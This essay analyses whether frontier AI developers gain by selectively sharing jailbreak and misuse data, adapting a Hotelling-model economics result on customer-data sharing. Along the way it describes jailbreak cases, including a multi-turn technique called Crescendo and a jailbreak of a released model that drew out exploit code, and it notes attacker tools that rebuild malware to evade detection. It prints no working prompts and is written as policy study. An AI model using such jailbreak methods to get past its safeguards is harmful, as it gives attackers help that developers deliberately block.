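# Can selective sharing of misuse and jailbreak data benefit every frontier AI developer and the public?

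## The question, the data and the test

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They compete for the same customers and face many of the same attackers. A common attack is the jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A developer that finds a jailbreak will often suspect that it also works on other companies' models, and must then decide whether to tell its rivals.

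Microsoft faced that decision in 2024, after its researchers discovered a technique they called Crescendo, which spreads an attack over several turns of a conversation. Crescendo worked against the best-known language models of the day and could get past many content filters. Microsoft told other AI vendors, so that they could check whether it affected them. It might have done otherwise. A company in that position can fix its own products, say nothing, and perhaps pick up some customers when a rival's model makes the news for the wrong reasons. (Or it may find that the scandal brings new regulation down on the whole industry, itself included.)

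A more disruptive case came in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which trains its own models and also sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud, found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding and on June 12 placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials had first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that users lost access by about ten that evening. The controls lasted until June 30. In its own tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the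 Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the finding as minor, and the tests don't show that the same jailbreak works on other models, since a model with looser safeguards may give that help without one. Still, the finding was relevant to several companies' products, although only Anthropic had to switch its models off.

Would frontier AI developers benefit from sharing data on jailbreaks and other signs of misuse with each other, and would anyone be worse off? *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022) shows that two competing firms earn less if they pool all their customer data, but that sharing data on well-chosen customers can leave both firms and every customer at least as well off. Whether this result also applies to misuse data depends on what the data are and whose gains and losses are counted.

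### Five kinds of data

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to prevent harmful use of its model. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. They run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block some of them. They also check who holds an account and review past activity for patterns of abuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar combination of training, blocking and monitoring. By running these safeguards, a developer learns a lot about how people try to misuse its models, and that knowledge is its misuse data.

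Some sharing already happens. In March 2025, the six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange material on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Dividing this material slightly more finely, into five kinds, shows what else each item reveals, which is not clear from those three categories.

The simplest item to share is a jailbreak example, which can be a prompt, a transcript, or a description of the technique. Its value depends a lot on the range of harmful requests it works on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call a jailbreak "universal" only if it consistently works across a wide variety of harmful requests. They cite research by one of them that combined simple, publicly known techniques and turned up dozens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models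 it covered. A jailbreak example shows the recipient a weakness in the giver's model, which the recipient could exploit if the giver has not yet fixed it. A transcript also contains the harmful answer. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, the screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Jailbreaks are also used as test questions, which lose their value once a model has trained on them. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its benchmark items private for this reason.

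Indicators of threat actors are traces a company can use to recognise an attacker, such as an account name, a network address, a payment card or a habitual way of phrasing requests. A developer that bans a group for writing malware could share the network addresses the group used, and other developers could search their own logs for them. But an indicator points to a person, who may be a paying customer of the recipient and may be innocent. An attacker who obtained a list of indicators could also learn how much the developer that shared it is able to detect.

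Conversations are bulkier and messier. A developer might share only those that a classifier or a human reviewer has flagged, or it might share raw logs. Either way, it hands over whatever the user typed, which could include medical worries, a client's source code or details of an unreleased product. Sharing only flagged conversations would still expose some of this material. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, so a file of flagged conversations from that model would presumably include plenty of ordinary debugging. Sharing conversations also poses a commercial problem, because they show what people use a product for and contain a strong model's answers, which a rival could use to train its own model (a practice known as distillation). The Forum's published examples of what members share do not include user conversations.

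Findings about dangerous capabilities concern what a model can do without its safeguards. A developer might discover in testing that an unreleased model can plan a step in making a pathogen that earlier models got wrong. Rivals with similarly strong models would want to know, because theirs may be able to do the same. They would also learn how strong the developer's next model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists offensive cyberattacks and "model autonomy" among the capabilities its members may discuss, and a company probably could not say much about either without revealing something about its product.

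The last kind is safeguard designs. Developers already publish these in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for example, describes the measures its members use or study and their known limits. Private sharing could add the working detail, such as the training data for the classifier that Anthropic built after Amazon's report, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker with that detail could practise against the safeguard. A rival would get engineering work for free, and some companies have done more of it than others. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5 came out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports attacks on four frontier models under identical conditions. The attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini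 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with strong safeguards therefore has more to give than to receive, at least for this kind of data.

Under indiscriminate pooling, each developer would give the others all its data of some broad kind, such as every flagged conversation. Under selective sharing, a rule determines which items developers share, and may also limit who receives them and what the recipients do with them. Such a rule could use severity. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. *New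 framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

Anthropic wrote its draft to help developers rank findings and talk to governments, but developers could also agree to share everything that scores 3 or more. That rule could miss serious jailbreaks, because the score depends on what the jailbroken model can do. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new in the giver's model may unlock a great deal in a rival's stronger one. The giver also does the scoring, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

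Outside researchers also find many jailbreaks, but Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one of the affected developers. Contracts can make this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under confidentiality terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether those terms let a researcher report the same jailbreak to a second company. So the decision to share a jailbreak often falls to the one developer that knows about it.

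### What counts as a benefit

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz use three tests, each of which compares a sharing arrangement with no sharing. An arrangement is individually rational if each firm does at least as well as it would without sharing. It is jointly rational if the firms' combined profit does not fall, even if one firm loses. It is a Pareto improvement if nobody in a stated group is worse off and at least one member is better off. The numbers below are invented. They show gains and losses relative to no sharing for two developers, A and B, and for three groups around them.

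| Arrangement | A | B | Users of A and B | Excluded developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pool all their data | −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| A gives B its jailbreaks for nothing | −1 | +3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A gives B its jailbreaks and B pays 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A and B swap jailbreaks and block more requests | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| A and B swap jailbreaks and attackers move to developer C | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

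Pooling everything leaves the two developers worse off by 4 in total, so no payment from one to the other could make both willing. If A hands over only its jailbreaks, without payment, the pair gain 2 in total. That is jointly rational, but A loses 1 and would refuse. If B pays A 2, each gains 1. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz make the general point that where firms can pay each other, any jointly rational arrangement can become individually rational. With the payment, this arrangement is a Pareto improvement for everyone in the table.

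Both swaps benefit A and B, so both pass if only those two developers count. In one swap, however, the developers may respond to what they have learned by blocking more requests. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report, but the company says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If users count too, a swap with this effect fails. In the other swap, users of A and B gain, but attackers who can no longer get through there go to C, a developer outside the agreement. C is worse off, and the public gains nothing because the attacks still happen. This is plausible because some frontier models can be broken for under $300. There are also many developers outside the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such policies, twice the Forum's membership, though the Forum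 says it wants to bring in other frontier companies.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz require that *every* consumer be at least as well off, which is stricter than requiring that consumers gain on average. A programmer whose harmless request is now refused is worse off, even if the average user gains. Almost any tightening of a safeguard would fail this test, so it is probably more useful to ask how each group fares as a whole, although that is a weaker test. The test also has to exclude attackers, who are users too, because the point of sharing is to make them worse off. Customer data doesn't raise this problem, because the people it describes are the same people whose welfare the economist is adding up.

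### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the case for thinking that selective sharing would work for frontier developers goes like this:

1. When competing firms pool all their customer data, their profits fall.
2. When they share data on selected customers only, profits and customer welfare can both rise.
3. Misuse data resemble customer data in the respects that drive (1) and (2).
4. So selective sharing of misuse data can benefit everyone.

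Gradwohl and Tennenholtz proved premises 1 and 2 in a model. The model's fit to real markets is more open to dispute than its algebra. It covers only two firms and their customers, but "everyone" in the conclusion also includes excluded developers and the public. The claim that those groups benefit needs a separate argument, even if the analogy is otherwise perfect.

The dispute is mainly over premise 3, a claim about how the data affect the market that no theorem supports. In the model, customer data matter because they let a firm set a personal price for each customer it knows, but nobody uses jailbreak data to set prices. If misuse data don't affect prices at all, the model gives no reason to expect full pooling to hurt developers, and so no reason to share selectively, although privacy and trade secrets might. Sharing might still benefit everyone, in which case the conclusion would be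 true even though the argument for it failed. But misuse data could also cause harm that customer data in the model do not, for instance by helping a rival build a better product, and a sharing rule based on the model would then be designed to prevent a different loss.

The answer may differ across the five kinds of data. An indicator of a threat actor is fairly similar to the data in the model because it describes a person who might also be a customer, whereas a safeguard design doesn't describe any customer.

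## How sharing customer data changes prices, profits and welfare

Premises 1 and 2 come from a model of two firms on a street. Harold Hotelling introduced the basic model in 1929, and economists still use it to study firms whose products are similar but not identical. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz added customer data and asked what happens when one firm shares some of its data with the other. The algebra requires only school calculus, and its details matter because two sharing rules that look almost alike can have opposite effects on customers.

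### The street

The street is a line of length 1, with firm A at 0 and firm B at 1. Customers are spread evenly along it, and a customer's position, θ, is her distance from A. She wants one unit of the product, which is worth v to her, and she bears a travel cost of t per unit of distance. Buying from A costs her A's price plus tθ, and buying from B costs her B's price plus t(1 − θ). Distance can also represent taste, so that a customer at 0.1 much prefers A's product and one at 0.5 has no preference. The firms have no production costs, so their profit on each sale equals the price. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that v is more than 2t, which makes it worthwhile for every customer to buy from one of the firms.

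All the results are multiples of t. The dollar figures assume that crossing the whole street costs $64. Profits and customer welfare are averages per person on the street, so a profit of $8 means a total of $800 if 100 people live there.

A firm's data on a customer is simply her location. A firm that knows it can offer her a personal price, which replaces its ordinary price for her. Everyone the firm does not know gets the same uniform price. Events happen in this order:

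1. The firms carry out whatever sharing they have agreed.
2. Each firm posts a uniform price for the customers it doesn't know.
3. A customer arrives. Any firm that knows her location offers her a personal price, having seen its rival's uniform price.
4. She buys from the firm that is cheaper for her once she has counted travel.

A firm with customer data sets its prices after its rival has posted a price, so it can undercut the rival for individual customers without lowering its price for everyone else.

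As a baseline, suppose neither firm has data. If A charges p and B charges q, the customer indifferent between them lives at 1/2 + (q − p)/2t. Each firm sets its price to maximise price times its share of the street, and both end up charging t. Each serves half the street and earns t/2 ($32). The average customer pays t and travels a quarter of the street, which leaves her with v − 5t/4.

### When only B has data

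If B knows where each customer lives and A does not, A has to charge everyone the same price p. B can cut its price to zero for any customer, so A keeps only the people who would rather pay p at A than get the product free from B. For them, p + tθ is less than t(1 − θ), so they live closer to A than 1/2 − p/2t. A's profit, p(1/2 − p/2t), is greatest at p = t/2, where A sells to the nearest quarter of the street and earns t/8 ($8).

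B charges each remaining customer as much as it can without losing her to A. This price is t(2θ − 1/2), which rises from zero for a customer at 1/4 to 3t/2 for one at B's location. Adding up these prices from 1/4 to 1 gives B a profit of 9t/16 ($36). B leaves its customers no better off than they would be at A, so every customer on the street pays a combined price and travel cost of t/2 + tθ. The average combined cost is t, so customer welfare is v − t.

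Some of the travel in this outcome is wasted. Customers between 1/4 and 1/2 live closer to A but buy from B, because B undercuts A's uniform price for each of them. If they bought from A instead, the savings in travel would leave more to divide between the firms and the customers. How that gain is divided, and whether anyone else is left worse off, depends on which customer data B shares.

If B shares everything, both firms make every customer a personal offer. The nearer firm wins each customer at a price equal to the difference in travel costs, which is t(1 − 2θ) on A's half of the street and t(2θ − 1) on B's. Each firm earns t/4 ($16). The wasted travel is gone, but the firms' combined profit has fallen from 11t/16 to t/2, so no payment between them can make both willing to share the data. The loss comes from B's half, where A used to charge at least t/2 and B could therefore add t/2 to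 each of its own prices. Once A has data on these customers too, it is willing to charge them as little as zero, and B has to cut every price there by t/2.

Indiscriminate pooling raises average customer welfare to v − 3t/4, but it doesn't benefit every customer. A customer who lives next door to A used to pay t/2, and now that A knows where she lives, it charges her t. Everyone in the quarter of the street nearest A pays more than before.

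### Choosing which customers to share

B could instead share only the people who are making the wasted trips, those from 1/4 up to 1/2. They switch to A. Nobody on B's half of the street appears in the shared data, so B's prices there hold up as long as A's uniform price does. It does hold up. A has no reason to lower it, since the customers whom a slightly lower price would attract already get personal offers, and no reason to raise it either, since it was already the best price for the people still paying it. A now earns 3t/16, B earns t/2, and customer welfare is v − 15t/16. (The paper prints 15t/6, a slip that would put customers far below where they started.)

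The firms' combined profit is the same as it was without sharing. If A pays B t/16 for the data, each firm earns what it did before, and customers are better off by t/16. No arrangement acceptable to both firms can benefit customers more, because travel is already at its minimum and customers receive all of the gain.

B might prefer a different rule, under which it shares data on nearly everyone on A's half of the street, from a small distance ε up to 1/2, and withholds data only on the people closest to A. A makes personal offers to everyone whose data is shared. Its uniform price now has to suit only the people closest to it, who prefer A strongly enough to accept a high price, so A raises it to t(1 − 2ε), which is almost t. Customers on B's half could still buy from A, but only at that higher uniform price, so B can charge each of them almost t/2 more.

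Both firms gain from this without either paying the other. As ε shrinks towards zero, A's profit rises to t/4 and B's to 3t/4, while average customer welfare falls to v − 5t/4. Combined profit and average customer welfare are then the same as when neither firm had data, because B's selective sharing reverses the extra competition that its data had caused. Customers on A's half are no worse off on average, since those nearest A lose what those further away gain. The average loss of t/4 across all customers comes entirely from B's half, where each customer pays t/2 more.

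This rule is selective and individually rational, but it harms customers. Premise 2 of the argument by analogy is only that profits and customer welfare *can* both rise. Whether they do depends on which customers' data the firms share, and firms left to themselves have a reason to choose this rule.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz point out that no value of ε, the size of the sliver, benefits both B and customers without payment. Without payment, B gains only if ε is below 3/16 (0.1875), while customers gain on average only if ε is above roughly 0.207.

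Under their narrower rule for helping everyone, B shares data on only the customers from 1/4 to 3/8. A's uniform price stays at t/2, for the same reasons as before. A gains 3t/64, B loses t/64, and customers as a group gain t/64. If t is $64, those amounts are $3, $1 and $1. If A then pays B $2, A, B and customers as a group each end up $1 better off.

| What B shares | A's uniform price | A's profit | B's profit | Average customer welfare |
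|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Neither firm has data) | t | t/2 ($32) | t/2 ($32) | v − 5t/4 (v − $80) |
| Nothing | t/2 | t/8 ($8) | 9t/16 ($36) | v − t (v − $64) |
| Everyone | applies to nobody | t/4 ($16) | t/4 ($16) | v − 3t/4 (v − $48) |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | t/2 | 3t/16 ($12) | t/2 ($32) | v − 15t/16 (v − $60) |
| Nearly all of 0 to 1/2 | almost t | t/4 ($16) | 3t/4 ($48) | v − 5t/4 (v − $80) |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | t/2 | 11t/64 ($11) | 35t/64 ($35) | v − 63t/64 (v − $63) |

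(The profits are before any payment from A to B. Dollar figures take t as $64.)

One customer's costs show where the gains in the bottom row come from. She lives at 5/16, in the middle of the shared stretch. Before sharing, she buys from B for $8 and spends $44 travelling 11/16 of the street, for a total of $52. After sharing, A charges her $24 and she spends $20 travelling 5/16 of the street, for a total of $44. She saves $8, which equals the price B used to charge her, and A gains a $24 sale, which equals the drop in her travel costs. Both equalities hold for everyone in the stretch.

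B was earning almost nothing from customers near 1/4, and the travel saving there is large, so transferring them to A is worthwhile. Closer to the middle of the street, B's old price is higher and the travel saving is smaller, and the two are equal at 3/8. Past that point, B loses more on each customer than A gains, so the best rule for the firms that leaves no customer worse off stops there.

The other half of the explanation is that A's uniform price stays the same, so nothing changes for customers outside the shared stretch. Those nearest A still pay t/2, and B's customers still have the same alternative, so B cannot raise their prices. B could gain from giving data away only if A's uniform price rose, which would hurt the customers who pay it. Acting alone, B can therefore never profit from a rule that leaves no customer worse off, and its reward must come from somewhere else.

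Requiring a sharing rule to benefit every customer can exclude one that is better for the firms and for customers as a group. Suppose B shares its data on all customers from 0.22 to 1/2 and A compensates B. The firms' combined profit is about $46.80, against $46 under the 1/4-to-3/8 rule, and average customer welfare is slightly higher too, at about v − $62.80. But three-quarters of customers are worse off, by up to $3.84 each, because A raises its uniform price and B's prices rise in response. The remaining quarter gain enough to raise the average.

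### Payment, or a favour in return

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz focus mainly on firms that both hold some data and can trade data for data. In the simplest version, the market consists of two streets of equal size. Only B knows the customers on one street, and only A knows those on the other. Without sharing, each firm is informed on one street and uninformed on the other, so it earns the average of 9t/16 and t/8, which is 11t/32. Then B shares its data on customers from 1/4 to 3/8, and A shares its data on the corresponding stretch of its own street, measured from B's end. Each firm loses t/64 on the street where it gives data and gains 3t/64 on the street where it receives data. Averaged over the two streets, each firm's profit rises to 23t/64 without any money changing hands, and no customer is worse off.

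Both firms can gain from the swap even if one holds more data than the other. On the shared stretch, A's personal prices run from t/2 down to t/4, an average of 3t/8, while the prices B gives up run from zero to t/4, an average of t/8. A firm therefore gains three times as much from receiving data as it loses from giving the same amount. This is why Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's condition for both firms to gain without payment is that their data holdings are within a factor of three of each other. If A alone knows 1,000 customers, B alone knows 2,500, and t is $64, B gives up $2,500 and receives $3,000, so it will agree. If B knew 4,000 customers, it would give up $4,000 for the same $3,000, and it would want either money or a smaller commitment.

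A more realistic market has four equal groups of customers: those neither firm knows, those only A knows, those only B knows, and those both know. This tests the result because each firm must set one uniform price for two groups it can't tell apart. It would like to charge t to customers neither firm knows and t/2 to those only its rival knows, so it compromises at 2t/3. Each firm earns 25t/72 in total.

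If the firms pool all their data, each firm's profit falls to 5t/16 (22.5t/72). Customers whom neither firm knows are also worse off, because the uniform price now applies only to them and rises to t. Among the sharing rules that leave no customer worse off, the most profitable has each firm share its data on customers between 1/6 and 1/3 of the way along the line, measured from its rival's end. Each firm's profit then rises to 26t/72. Selective sharing is more profitable than both alternatives, but only 4% more profitable than the better one. If running the exchange or defending it in court cost the firms more than that gain, they would do better not to share.

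### Who decides which customers to share

The rule that helps customers and the rule that exploits them both involve customers on A's half of the street, so an outsider might struggle to tell them apart. In *Selling Data to a Competitor*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023) address this problem, again for the case where only one firm has data, but without assuming that customers are evenly spread along the street. A general form of the helpful rule still works. The firm shares data on every customer from the one who would be indifferent between the firms without sharing up to the point halfway between her and the middle of the street. If customers are evenly spread, these are the customers between 1/4 and 3/8 of the way along the street.

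Premise 1, that indiscriminate pooling reduces firms' profits, holds less generally. It is true when customers are spread evenly along the street, but for some other distributions, sharing all the data raises the firms' combined profit. The increase is never as large as the one from sharing a well-chosen selection.

In the 2023 paper, the firms earn the most when B shares its data on the whole of A's half of the market, without holding back a sliver. Nobody who would ever buy from A then faces A's uniform price, so A loses nothing by setting it very high, at v − t/2. With A's price that high, B can charge its own customers the full value they place on the product, which gives B a profit of v/2 − t/8. This outcome is fragile because A has no positive reason to choose that price over a lower one, and a lower price would shrink the extra profit. Holding back a sliver makes the outcome dependable,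 since A then has real customers from whom it wants a high price.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz propose a consent requirement to steer firms away from such rules. B could share data only about customers who agreed in advance to let the other firm have it. People in the nearest quarter have a good reason to refuse, because A would charge them more if it knew where they lived. If they do refuse, the firms' most profitable remaining rule is the one that leaves nobody worse off.

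This result depends on the right customers refusing consent. In another equilibrium, everyone on A's half consents and the firms use the exploitative rule. No single customer can escape it by refusing, because A would then treat her as an unknown customer and charge her the very high uniform price. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz argue that customers would gravitate to the good equilibrium because it is the best they can do without leaving any of them worse off. It may be unrealistic to expect this of people clicking through a consent form.

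*Softening Competition through Unilateral Sharing of Customer Data* (Choe, Cong and Wang, 2022) also starts with one informed firm and one uninformed, and lets the informed firm share whatever data is best for itself. On the street as drawn here, B would share data on the customers from about 0.03 to 0.29. With no payment between the firms, A's profit rises from 0.125t to about 0.21t and B's from 0.56t to about 0.87t. B loses the customers between 0.25 and 0.29, whom it used to serve, but gains more from A's higher uniform price. The paper's advice to a data-rich firm is to share data on customers who lean towards its rival, but to withhold data on those most loyal to that rival.

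They prove that customer welfare always falls when the informed firm picks its preferred rule, for any distribution of customers that meets a standard technical condition. In the model, letting customers insist on A's uniform price whenever it is lower than their personal one leaves every customer worse off than with no sharing. A then has an incentive to keep its uniform price high, because that price caps its personal ones. B benefits from the high price while sharing fewer customers, only those from 0 to about 0.15, and takes over the customers between there and 0.25 whom A used to serve.

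### Where the results depend on the model

The finding that data makes firms compete harder long predates both papers. In *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, Thisse and Vives (1988) let two firms choose between individual prices and one price for all. Both choose individual prices in the only equilibrium, even though both may earn more with uniform prices. In the numbers above, likewise, each firm earns t/4 when both know every customer and t/2 when neither knows any. But the outcome depends on who moves first. A later paper, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy: the role of the pricing game rules*, lets the firm with individual prices commit before its rival does. If customers then value the product little, both firms may settle on uniform prices. If they value it a great deal, one firm sets a uniform price and the other sets individual prices.

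A more serious challenge to premise 1 is that firms may agree to share data before they collect it. In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, the data already exist. *Behavior-Based Personalized Pricing* (Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay, 2022) adds an earlier period in which firms acquire the data by selling to customers. Each firm learns the locations of the customers it sells to, so without sharing, the firms compete harder for market share and first-period prices fall to 3t/14 and t/14. If they have agreed beforehand to pool everything they learn, winning a customer gives neither firm an information advantage, and both charge t.

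The promise makes the second period somewhat more competitive, but its first-period effect is far larger. Over the two periods, each firm earns 3t/4 with pooling. Without it, one earns 31t/98 (about 0.32t) and the other 73t/196 (about 0.37t), so indiscriminate pooling here more than doubles both firms' profits. Pooling also raises the average customer's combined price and travel costs from 37t/42 to 5t/3, although total welfare rises a little because more people buy from the nearer firm.

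This result depends on the firms deciding about sharing before they gather the data. If they decide afterwards, they have already lost the first-period benefit and choose not to share. They also choose not to share when prices are so high relative to v that some people buy nothing in the first period. A firm's attitude to pooling may therefore be better evidence of whether it still has data to collect than of what the data contain.

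In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) use a general model with any number of firms and find that the effect of personal prices depends on how many people buy. Personal prices hurt firms and help customers when nearly everyone buys, as on Hotelling's street, but do the reverse when many people are priced out. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that v exceeds 2t, which puts their model firmly in the first case. Rhodes and Zhou also find that customers can be worst off when some firms have data and others do not. That doesn't happen on the street with evenly spread customers, where the average customer does better with one informed firm than with none, and better still with two. In a market where it does happen, customers have more to gain from sharing than the street model implies.

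The kind of data matters too. Jentzsch, Sapi and Suleymanova (2013), in *Targeted Pricing and Customer Data Sharing among Rivals*, distinguish between which brand a customer prefers and how strongly she cares, which corresponds to letting t vary from person to person. In their model, firms share only data on how strongly customers care, and are more inclined to do so when customers are fairly similar in this respect. So two firms might both profit from sharing this data while both refusing to share data on which brand customers prefer.

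*The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) models two firms that sell an identical product, without Hotelling's street. Some customers are captive, meaning that they only ever consider one firm, and the rest buy from whichever is cheaper. The Pareto improvement on Hotelling's street exists only because some customers were travelling to the wrong shop. In this model there is no travel to save, so a gain for everybody has to come from customers buying more. High prices make people buy less, and those lost sales benefit nobody. If each customer instead bought exactly one unit whatever the price, a dollar more for the firms would always be a dollar less for customers, and no sharing rule could help both.

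In one of Tekdir's worked examples, giving firms full information about customers lowers both industry profit and customer welfare. In the example, 40% of customers are captive to one firm, 20% are captive to the other, and the remaining 40% shop around. When the firms can't tell these customers apart, industry profit is 0.7 and customer welfare is about 1.154. When both firms can see exactly who is captive, profit falls to 0.6 and customer welfare to 1.1. Tekdir also reports a result by Yanlin Chen, Xianwen Shi and Jun Zhang for the same kind of market. They found that the division of customers into groups that is best for firms always lowers customer welfare, but the division that is best for customers can also leave firms better off. In three separate models, then, the form of sharing that firms prefer harms customers, and a less harmful form exists.

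Outsiders seldom know enough to find the gentler way. To check that B shares data on only the customers from 1/4 to 3/8, a regulator would need to know where people live on the street and what A would otherwise have charged them. Tekdir notes that a competition authority reviewing a data-sharing arrangement usually knows more about overall demand than about how many customers are captive to each firm, and that the mix varies between parts of a market and over time. The firms know more, but they have a reason to pick the other rule.

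All of this is theory, and it relies on truly personal prices. Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay acknowledge that such prices may be in limited use, although they see them spreading in some industries. When Choe, Cong and Wang let the firm that receives data set only one special price for the whole group it learns about, that firm extracts less from those customers. In many cases the informed firm then shares the same data as it would under fully personal prices, and customers are better off, though the receiving firm earns less.

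A firm can also gain by giving its data to a rival for free. 190 Research Blog's *Why Specialist Firms Willingly Give Their Data to Big-Tech Rivals* summarises work by Hemant Bhargava and colleagues on a specialist firm whose market a large technology company has entered. Because the two firms also interact through other markets, sharing the data can raise both firms' profits, though customers may lose.

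In nearly all these models, data are useful because they tell a firm what to charge. Tsoy and Konstantinov's *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* instead considers firms that train machine-learning models on shared data. A firm that shares gets a better model from the data it receives in return, but its rival's product improves too, and the firm can lose more sales to that improvement than it gains from its own. Here B cannot limit the loss by sharing data only about customers whose departure hardly matters to it, because a rival with a better product can compete harder for everyone on the street.

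## Which premises survive when the data describe attackers

In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, two firms compete for the customers their data describe. Developers mostly want to get rid of the people described by misuse data, so nothing corresponds to the model's central price war. The other terms are easier to match. Developers correspond to firms, misusers to customers, and a customer's location to what a developer knows about an attack, such as the technique, tools or accounts behind it.

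| In the customer-data model | Counterpart for misuse data | Does it work the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | Two frontier developers | Yes, though there are more than two |
| Customers | Misusers | No, because developers want fewer of them |
| A customer's location | What a developer knows about an attack | Partly, but attackers change their methods |
| Travel cost | The effort of switching to another model | Partly, but it is low, and many attackers use several models at once |
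| A personal price | Banning an account or blocking a known technique | No, because a ban earns nothing |
| The uniform price | Safeguards that apply to every user | Partly, because both fall on people the firm can't tell apart |
| Winning a rival's customer | Receiving an attacker whom a rival has blocked | No, because the recipient loses |

In Hotelling's model, pooling customer data costs the firms money because each can then bid for customers whom only the other used to know. Developers don't compete for misusers this way. If A tells B about a group that runs romance scams, B won't offer the group a discount, and A won't cut its own price to keep it. So premise 3 of the argument by analogy, that misuse data resemble customer data in the respects that matter, is false for the mechanism Gradwohl and Tennenholtz studied. Pooling misuse data might still hurt developers, and selective sharing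 might still help them, but something other than prices would have to explain it.

Some misusers bring in revenue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men through a fake dating service. The network used ChatGPT accounts and one account on OpenAI's API, the paid service that connects other companies' software to its models. OpenAI banned all the accounts, presumably because the trouble they caused far outweighed the fees.

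In other cases, the paying customer is a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took AI access keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If Anthropic had shared only the account name, that name would have led rival developers to the company whose key was stolen.

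Location is also a poor stand-in for knowledge of an attack, because a location stays the same no matter who knows it, while attackers respond to being detected. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products were catching its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer caught. An indicator taken from that malware could be out of date before a rival had searched its logs for a match. If the rival did find a match and acted on it, the attacker would also learn from that response.

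The uniform price has a closer counterpart in safeguards. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz separate the direct effect of sharing, on customers whose data the firms share, from an indirect effect on everyone else. The indirect effect arises because the uniform price now applies to a different group. Safeguards could work similarly. If B can recognise and ban a scam group's accounts, fewer attackers remain among the users it knows nothing about, and it might be able to make its classifiers less strict. Sharing jailbreaks would more likely have the opposite effect, since blocking a new technique tends to block some harmless requests as well. Either way, ordinary users would notice a change in how often the model refuses them, but they would pay the same price.

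### Where blocked misusers go

A firm on the street gains a sale when the other loses a customer, but a developer may gain a new attacker when a rival blocks a misuser. A developer that bans a scam group and tells nobody may therefore have solved its own problem partly by passing it to rivals.

Many misusers already use several companies' models, so they don't need to move. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as increasingly common among the groups OpenAI bans. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), one Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing tools that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had disrupted was the same group Anthropic had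 flagged in a threat report. In such cases, each company sees only part of the operation, so their data could be more useful combined. In the street model, a second firm's data about a customer adds nothing to the first firm's, because the customer's location already describes them completely.

OpenAI's 2026 report includes a case that looks more like displacement. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports by this user mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it doesn't know whether another model drafted the plan.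 (The campaign seems to have achieved little, and the highest number of views on any of its YouTube videos was four.)

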